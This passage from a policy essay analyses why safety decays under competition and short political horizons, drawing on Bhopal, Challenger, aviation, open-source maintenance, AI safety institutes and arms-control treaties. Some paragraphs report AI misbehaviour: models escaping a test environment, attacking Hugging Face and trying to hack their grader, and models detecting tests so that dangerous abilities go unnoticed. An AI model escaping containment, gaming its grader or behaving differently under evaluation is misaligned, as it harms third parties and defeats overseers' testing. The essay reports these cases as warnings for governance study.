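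The elections gave legislators a reason to move towards regulation and will bring in some who already favour it, but they don't show that sitting members changed their minds. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger over data centres. Data centres are close and visible to their neighbours and may raise their electricity bills, and the disaster research suggests that voters notice such things. A legislator could satisfy these voters by blocking a data centre without doing anything about shutdown mechanisms or testing. Fewer data centres might slow AI development, but wouldn't necessarily make developers more careful.

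### If the harm is close

The fifth premise looks weakest if AI could do serious harm within a few years. Estrada quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as writing that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". If they are right, many of today's leaders could still be in charge when the harm comes. The official with a 20 percent yearly chance of leaving gives a harm three years away a weight of 51 percent, nearly five times the weight of one ten years away.

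Even 51 percent is too low for a disaster that kills everyone. Officials can leave a flooded city for their successors to deal with, but human extinction would kill them and their children too, so even a selfish politician with a year left in office has good reason to fear it happening in 2030. If leaders who believe in that danger keep racing, fear of a rival explains their behavior better than impatience does. The Anthropic prospectus fits this explanation. By Mowshowitz's account, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. Anthropic has since taken a few steps alone, but a perfectly patient company could hold the view Mowshowitz describes.

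Impatience can still make rivalry worse. In the earlier example with a 12 percent joint risk, a disaster with a loss of 60 was bad enough that each state would pause whatever the other did. Suppose the disaster were three years away, while the gains from racing came at once. If leaders gave the disaster 51 percent of its full weight, they would count the loss as about 31 and be in a stag hunt. If they gave it 11 percent, they would count the loss as about 6 and be in a prisoner's dilemma.

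The objection also does little to address the problem of present bias. A manager who gives every future outcome half the weight of an immediate one discounts a harm next year as much as the same harm in ten years. She may therefore keep postponing a safety review by another month, even if she expects trouble soon. A deadline set in advance would help her more than another warning.

Nearness matters most for harms that leaders expect to suffer or be blamed for, such as losing control of a system or a large cyberattack during their term. It matters less when most of the victims would be strangers, or when nobody could trace the damage to a particular decision. It doesn't apply to harms that build up over decades, such as a slow concentration of power or the neglect of safeguards that have worked for years. For those, the 0.1 percent in the last row of the table is closer to the incentive faced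 by an official who serves a short term.

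## Long-range planning and the decay of safety systems

Building a safe system eventually ends, but somebody has to keep inspecting, repairing and paying for it as long as it runs. The value of this work is hard to judge because nothing usually goes wrong for a while even if an inspector skips it. After ten years without an accident, an official can't tell whether the safeguards prevented ten accidents or none, so cutting them is an easy way to save money.

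A well-maintained safety system can still become inadequate as conditions change. A flood wall that held back the storms of 1960 may be too low for those of 2030, even if every brick is sound. Long-range plans therefore need to pay for upgrades as well as repairs.

### How risk builds up

Suppose a safety system has a 1 percent chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. (The sum is the same as for several developers in a single period.) Much depends on whether the yearly risk rises or falls:

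| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, steady | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1%, steady | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 1% at first, halving every 25 years | 9.6% | 31.4% | 37.5% |
| 1% at first, doubling every 25 years | 9.6% | 53.1% | 97.9% |

If the yearly risk of failure stays constant, even at a very low level, a failure will eventually happen. But if people halve the yearly risk every 25 years, the total risk of failure stays below 40 percent forever. So a society that wants to use a dangerous technology indefinitely has to keep making it safer.

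The three rows that start at 1 percent are identical for the first decade, so no one can tell from early experience whether a system is improving or decaying. Early experience is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. The chance of a decade without a failure is 90 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent, and still 60 percent at a yearly risk of 5 percent.

### Why safety declines

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody planned for and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators were misled, so they cut back the water cooling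 the reactor. Perrow argued that adding safety devices may not help, because each device makes the system more complicated.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a more gradual decay of safety standards. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had assumed that hot gas would never damage them. In 1981, they found damage after the second shuttle flight. The shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage and judged it acceptable, and they did the same when later flights returned with worse damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather would stiffen the rings. Their managers backed them at first, then gave way when NASA objected. The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people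 aboard. Vaughan found that most of those involved had followed the rules, so stricter rules might not have saved the crew.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen put more weight on money and effort. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured an organisation working inside three limits. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to avoid overwork, and both tend to move the organisation towards an accident. They notice costs and tiredness every day, but they don't know exactly where the accident limit is until they cross it.

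The differences matter for AI. Perrow's accidents don't require any decline in safety, because the danger is there from the first day, so slowing a race wouldn't remove it. He thought people should give up the most dangerous of these technologies, including nuclear power. Normalization can happen in a well-funded organisation, and the best protection is probably outsiders who haven't grown used to the faults. Rasmussen's account fits the argument about competition most closely, since rivals add to the pressure to cut costs and meet deadlines.

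### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Indian authorities have paid compensation for more than 5,000 deaths, and some estimates of the death toll exceed 15,000.

The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company. Farmers had bought less pesticide than the company expected, so the plant was losing money, and managers cut staff and put off repairs. Methyl isocyanate reacts with water and gives off heat, which speeds up the reaction. The plant had several safeguards against this:

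| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the tank cold, so that any reaction would start slowly | Managers had shut it down months earlier |
| Spare tank | Take the chemical from a tank in trouble | It already held some of the chemical, and operators didn't use it |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Workers had removed a corroded pipe and not replaced it |
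| Water sprays | Bring down gas in the air | The jets didn't reach high enough |

Water got into a full tank late that evening. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while others blamed botched pipe washing. Operators saw the pressure rising but didn't trust their gauges, which were often wrong. By the time they realised the reading was accurate, the tank was rumbling and they had nothing that could stop the gas.

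Engineers use several safeguards because they are unlikely to all fail at once. Suppose a dangerous reaction starts once in ten years, and each of three safeguards independently fails one time in ten. The chance of a disaster is then 0.01 percent a year. If neglect raises each safeguard's failure rate to one in two, the chance is 1.25 percent, or 125 times higher, yet the plant looks the same on almost every day. The safeguards at Bhopal weren't independent, because they all relied on the same shrinking budget.

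Better upkeep alone might not have prevented the disaster, because the scrubber and flare were probably too small for such a violent release, a design fault. But working refrigeration would have given the operators more time.

None of this equipment was fail-safe in the way Westinghouse's brake is. A leak in the brake pipe stops the train, but when the cooling stopped at Bhopal, the tank got warmer and the plant kept running. If managers had had to empty the tank whenever they turned off the refrigeration, they would have felt the consequences of neglect immediately.

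Perrow later said that Bhopal wasn't what he called a "normal accident", because the failures were too ordinary. Rasmussen's explanation fits better, and he cited Bhopal as an example of organisations drifting towards an accident under competitive pressure.

### Can organisations stay reliable?

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. The researchers credited constant training, plenty of backups, leaders who put safety first, and letting the people closest to the danger make decisions. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor can halt a landing if the deck looks unsafe.

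Scott Sagan tested this school against Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, although the weapons should have been an easy case for the optimists. The military had money, discipline and every reason to avoid a mistake, and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure (probably a bear) climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang, and pilots who believed war had begun ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

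Backup safety measures sometimes added to the danger. In 1968, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland, where it had been circling to check whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the early-warning radar. If the bomber had hit the radar, American commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

It's hard to say what a near miss proves, since the officer at Volk Field could be an example of either luck or a last safeguard that worked. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had described how some organisations achieve remarkable records, and had never claimed that they could do so forever. Sagan's evidence still counts heavily against treating a clean record as proof that a system is safe.

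### What aviation has

Aviation is the strongest evidence that competition doesn't always erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of being killed fell from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

Regulators check a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and each aircraft may fly only while its maintenance is up to date. A neglected aircraft is therefore grounded by default, which applies fail-safe design to upkeep. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes. Pilots have an unusually strong reason to care about safety because they share the risk, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them.

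Even this system can fail. Boeing, hurrying to match a new Airbus, gave its 737 MAX software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators grounded every 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and American airlines couldn't fly passengers on them for about 20 months.

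AI so far has little of aviation's safety system. Some state laws require incident reports, but AI models have no equivalent of an airworthiness certificate, which lapses if an aircraft is not maintained. Nobody can withdraw a model from use once other people have downloaded its weights. Aviation also became safe by learning from many crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people, whereas some people fear that the first AI disaster could be too large to learn from. Lessons from a crash remain useful because an airliner may stay in production for decades, but lessons from one AI model may not hold for the next.

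AI models are also harder to test than aircraft wings, which behave the same whether or not they are being inspected. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the International AI Safety Report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

### Who maintains shared software?

Upkeep is also a collective action problem when many people depend on something that nobody is responsible for maintaining. OpenSSL is free software that encrypts a large share of web traffic. In April 2014, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. The flaw had been in released versions for two years. At the time, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer, although some of the world's richest companies relied on it.

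Olson's theory doesn't fully explain this, since any one of those companies would have gained far more from a second developer than the salary would have cost. Within weeks of the news about Heartbleed, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others pledged millions of dollars for OpenSSL and similar projects, so cost wasn't the main obstacle. Most users probably assumed that somebody was looking after the code, and nothing before Heartbleed had shown them otherwise.

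AI has since made flaws like Heartbleed much cheaper to find. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its models to search important software for security flaws, and it publishes a ledger of those it reports to open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

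| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over five months, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog nearly tripled. Anthropic reported six or seven flaws in that period for each one that maintainers repaired. Some of the reports were too recent for maintainers to have acted on.

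The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts only 217 repairs, 15 of them since early September, while the list of findings grew by nearly 12,000. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, whereas 629 includes repairs that maintainers released without answering Anthropic. Most of the findings are candidates that nobody has checked, so comparing them with repairs makes the neglect look worse than it is. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws. On either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

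There are too few people to review software flaws, and Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" in reporting them. Outside firms had checked 6,376 possible flaws by November and confirmed 94 percent of them, but only 1,862 of the checked flaws had gone to maintainers. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without that check. Skipping the check speeds up reporting but leaves volunteers to sort real flaws from false alarms. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. KIberblick says an "avalanche" of reports of less serious flaws from all sources has led the developers to accept such reports only in public.

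The company that finds a flaw gets credit and good publicity for its model, but the volunteer who repairs it is unpaid. Other users of the software can free ride on the repair. Unrepaired flaws become more dangerous as attackers get better models, although the harm seems small so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic.

AI might eventually do the repairs as well. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave two mid-2026 models six serious and complicated flaws to repair. The models seldom succeeded completely. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and sometimes changed what the program did. Six hard cases are a small sample, and developers have since released stronger models. Meanwhile, careful checking can help. KIberblick's own project has reported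 120 flaws, each with a proof that maintainers can follow, and the maintainers have repaired 80 percent of them. But checking takes time, and somebody would have to pay for it on the scale of Anthropic's list.

### Starting again with each model

A frontier developer replaces its models every few months, and much of the safety work has to start again each time. Tests become less useful as models improve, because once every model scores near the top, a test can't show which are more dangerous. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that models went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Monitors also need updating, since one that catches an old model's deceptive behavior may miss a new model's.

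Staff who understand the safeguards can leave for a rival and take undocumented knowledge with them. The authority to stop a release is perhaps the easiest safeguard to lose, because a developer can keep it on paper long after anyone dares to use it. If ten models with known faults have been released without a disaster, anyone who wants to stop the eleventh will struggle to persuade colleagues. Engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch faced the same difficulty, because earlier shuttles had returned safely despite damage to their O-ring seals.

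If a safety team needs four months to test a model properly and a new model arrives every three, then after a year the team will be starting on the fourth model as the fifth arrives. The company must then expand the team, cut the tests or delay the models, and a company in a race will be tempted to cut the tests. AI could do more of the testing, which would help a good deal, but a tester built from a similar model might share the blind spots of the model it is testing.

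An incident in July 2026 showed how safeguards can lag behind capability. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Amodei writes that the models also tried to hack the system grading them, and that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

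The test was itself a safety measure, since developers need to know what a model can do before they release it. But that means the test environment has to contain a model whose abilities nobody has measured yet. If engineers design it around what the last model could do, it will be weakest just when a new model is much more capable. (A stronger environment may also tempt a developer to test something riskier.)

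If The New York Times was right that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months earlier, the incident looks more like the failures Vaughan and Rasmussen describe than those Perrow describes, and more careful management might have prevented it.

*OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had then strengthened its safeguards. Aviation also improved by investigating failures and fixing their causes. This approach worked for OpenAI because the damage was small. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast may be too gloomy, but learning from an accident like that would be far more expensive.

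### Government AI institutes

If developers let their safeguards weaken, government testers might notice. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes after the first international AI safety summit in 2023, but the institutes have fared very differently.

The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In its best reported quarter, Anthropic took in roughly $10 million every two hours.

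The centre has also lost leaders and some of its independence. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress started asking why. Officials have since asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior people will move there. Critics fear politicians will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

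Congress has shown some interest in strengthening the centre. In June, a House committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law with $20 million a year until 2032, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill's sponsor called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody knew yet how much the centre would need. OpenAI has asked for more money for the centre, so at least one developer wants stronger government testers.

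Political turnover explains the American centre's troubles better than complacency after a long quiet period, since they came within three years of its founding and during alarming incidents. A new administration inherited an institute that it hadn't created and whose purpose it partly disagreed with. An institute set up by law would be harder to weaken in this way, though it would still depend on Congress for money each year.

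The British institute also changed its name, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in 2025, but kept testing and publishing. In October 2025, Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to cut the institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million and hold it there until 2030 to "maintain current operations". With 2 percent inflation, the £60 million in the final year would buy about 6 percent less than in the first. Maintaining current operations is also a poor target because the systems to be tested are improving so quickly that the testing must improve too.

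A year later, the government changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, a 50% increase on the £240 million planned for the four years to 2030. So a government can pay for upkeep without an agreement with its rivals. Britain has no frontier developer as large as the leading American ones, so it may have less to lose from strict testing. The money also came three months after the Hugging Face incident, when the danger was easy to see, much as California voted for flood control a year after Hurricane Katrina.

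## What earlier dangerous technologies show

Governments have tried several times to control a dangerous technology without a higher authority to enforce the rules. Four of these attempts are useful tests of the argument about fail-safe AI: the Baruch Plan for nuclear energy, the ban on biological weapons, the nuclear agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. For each, we can ask who stood to gain by not cooperating, whether anyone could detect it, how much a lapse would harm others, who paid for compliance, and whether the arrangement lasted.

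### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, an American committee proposed giving an international authority control of nearly all dangerous nuclear work. Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the authority would have owned every uranium and thorium mine in the world.

This design would have made cheating easier to recognise. An inspector who finds a national nuclear plant normally has to work out how its owner intends to use it. If only the authority may run such plants, any other plant is a violation. The American negotiator Bernard Baruch called this "an unambiguous danger signal" in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that the planners thought it almost impossible for a country to hide the whole process, from mine to bomb.

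Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would dispose of its bombs only when the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, states would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six. *Soviet’s Proposal*, a report from July, adds that each state would punish violators within its own borders, which would have made the Soviet government responsible for punishing its own bomb makers.

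Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would make the first concession on nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the United States was rapidly shrinking its army and saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe. If it had destroyed its bombs and the inspectors had never arrived, it would have lost that protection for nothing. If the Soviet Union had let inspectors in first, it would have exposed its secret bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. It would also have lost its veto in an organisation where most members sided with the United States.

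The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet archives make this less clear evidence than it seems that rivals can't check or trust each other. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies, though only within the Security Council system. According to the article, his diplomacy was mainly a way to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly.

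Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. If so, the two countries were in deadlock, and better inspections wouldn't have helped. But Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. That sounds more like a stag hunt, in which each side refuses because it expects the other to refuse. Both remarks may be true, and nobody can know what Stalin would have done if he had trusted Truman.

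*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from efforts to control nuclear weapons between 1944 and 1951 that radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". The Baruch Plan, a US proposal of 1946, would have put atomic energy under international control. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the main technical adviser on the report it drew from, called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Governments and companies may likewise find it easy to endorse slowing AI down while nobody has proposed specific terms.

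Even if states had reached an agreement, it might have needed major revision within ten years. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant than the planners had believed, which made controlling the mines unworkable. Better algorithms could similarly weaken limits on AI chips.

### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that the convention has no formal means of verification.

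The United States gave up fairly little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had already ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union. His advisers thought such weapons were slow and unpredictable in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons anyway. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly have helped weaker countries.

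The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In about 1973, it founded Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines but also developed weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so satellite photographs of the buildings proved little.

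In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak from a weapons plant but couldn't prove it. Details of Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, reached them only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

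A superpower broke the treaty on an enormous scale for nearly twenty years, and its rivals learned the details mostly from a defector. This case supports the fourth premise better than any other.

Inspections might also have helped by showing that the other side was not cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were secretly making biological weapons too, until he toured American sites in December 1991. His superiors may have known better, but without inspections he had little way to check this belief.

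Alibek also describes how the Sverdlovsk leak happened. Workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe, and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. If he is right, this was an ordinary maintenance failure, and the people it killed were the cheating state's own citizens. A state that hides a programme also hides it from outsiders who might have noticed such a mistake, and a secret AI project would have the same weakness.

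Later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed protocol, partly because it doubted that the inspections would catch cheating. American drug companies also feared for their trade secrets. The same inspections can therefore be too weak for a government and too intrusive for its companies. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that the convention still has no independent inspection body.

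*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties and that none has withdrawn. This record is weak evidence of compliance, because a party that wants to leave must give three months' notice and explain itself to the Security Council, which would largely reveal its plans. It is easier to stay in and cheat. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, and Russia accuses the United States.

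The ban on biological weapons probably does some good, since no government now boasts of having them and one that wants them has to work in secret. But the ban relies mostly on states not wanting these weapons very much, and few governments or companies feel that way about advanced AI.

### Nuclear agreements after 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The following year, the two countries set up the "hotline", a direct link between their capitals. It cost little, and neither side could gain much by cheating on it.

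That year they also agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because instruments couldn't reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake at a distance. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union offered three at most. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had harmed people in many countries, but testing continued underground and the treaty did little to slow the arms race.

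The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so the two countries froze the number of missile launchers. Both then fitted their missiles with several warheads each, and the number of warheads rose sharply.

*Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that the SALT talks were still useful because they prepared the way for treaties that did cut arsenals. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy an entire class of medium-range missiles, 2,692 in all, and to let each other's inspectors watch. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. The treaties explain only part of this fall, because the Cold War also ended,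 and in 1991 both countries withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without signing a treaty.

| Agreement | What it covers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Communication in a crisis | Still in place |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests, except underground | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons | Still in force, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
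| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Medium-range missile treaty (1987) | Missiles based on land | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | All nuclear tests | Never came into force |
| New START (2010) | Long-range weapons, including a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

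The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them. In return, those members get help with nuclear power, and the five promise to work towards disarmament. International inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts the treaty's relative success with the failure of the Baruch Plan, but notes the criticism that such arrangements entrench the most advanced states. American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany probably did as much as the treaty to keep them from building bombs.

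Two changes made possible nuclear agreements that had been out of reach in 1946. Summerscales describes how satellites, seismic instruments and air sampling gradually got around the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors. Each country also had so many weapons that a little cheating hardly mattered. If Russia had hidden 50 warheads while the limit was 1,550, it would have had about 3 percent more than allowed, which would not have given it a realistic chance of winning a war. Verification therefore didn't have to be very good, but it would have to be for AI if one secret training run could give a state a decisive lead.

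### The end of New START

The expiry of New START left the United States and Russia without a limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war in Ukraine.

Russia offered to keep the main limits for a while, but the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*). By late September, the two countries still hadn't begun negotiating. A Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

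On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Russia's President Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks after meeting in Shenzhen. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they also set no timetable and that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply.

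That morning, Trump had told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. He said the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 of his own in return, and that "it's a hard thing to do for me". States have argued since 1946 about who should give up what, and when, and that dispute has changed less than the technology.

New START also had a design fault that matters for fail-safe AI. It ended on a fixed date, so when the United States and Russia failed to act, its limits disappeared and both were free to build. A neglected aircraft, by contrast, has to stay on the ground. Governments could write an AI agreement whose limits stay in place until the parties agree to change them. A party could still leave, but it would have to decide to do so publicly.

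### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and governments soon strengthened this to an almost complete ban.

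The United States had good reason to act even if nobody else did. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) quotes official American estimates made at the time, which put the Montreal Protocol's cost to the country at $21 billion and its benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. Acting alone would have cost the same and brought about $1.4 trillion in benefits, some 65 times the cost. In Olson's terms, the countries affected were a privileged group.

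Most countries had weaker reasons, so the protocol changed their incentives. It banned members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling to them. A country that stayed out to make cheap CFCs therefore lost many of its customers. Rich countries also agreed in 1990 to pay poorer ones for the cost of switching, and China and India joined soon afterwards. These payments continue, and in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

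Substitutes helped persuade the industry to accept a ban on CFCs. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. DuPont had opposed regulation for years. Once it expected rules anyway, it preferred a worldwide ban to a national one, because a worldwide ban would create a market for substitutes that DuPont could make and keep foreign rivals from undercutting it with CFCs.

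Scientists can also detect cheating without entering the country responsible. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since 2012. The next year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China, where the government's own inspectors had missed or ignored the violation. China's government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

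Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The 2026 ozone hole was still the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but the US government science agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather. It quotes an estimate that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if these chemicals were still as common as they were in 2000.

Even protection of the ozone layer is hard to maintain. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. At a November meeting, member countries couldn't agree on how to run new monitoring stations. They also discussed a mismatch between the amount of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere and what countries report, and responded by encouraging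 members to share data voluntarily. Some factories are still allowed to use ozone-depleting gases as ingredients for other chemicals, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that leaks from this source could help delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years.

The Montreal Protocol is nonetheless the best evidence against the argument. Leaders accepted costs during their own terms to prevent harm that would mostly come decades later. The agreement still works nearly forty years later.

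### The Asilomar meeting

Researchers sometimes restrain themselves before governments act. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, they complied. The following February, about 140 people, most of them researchers, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the experiments.

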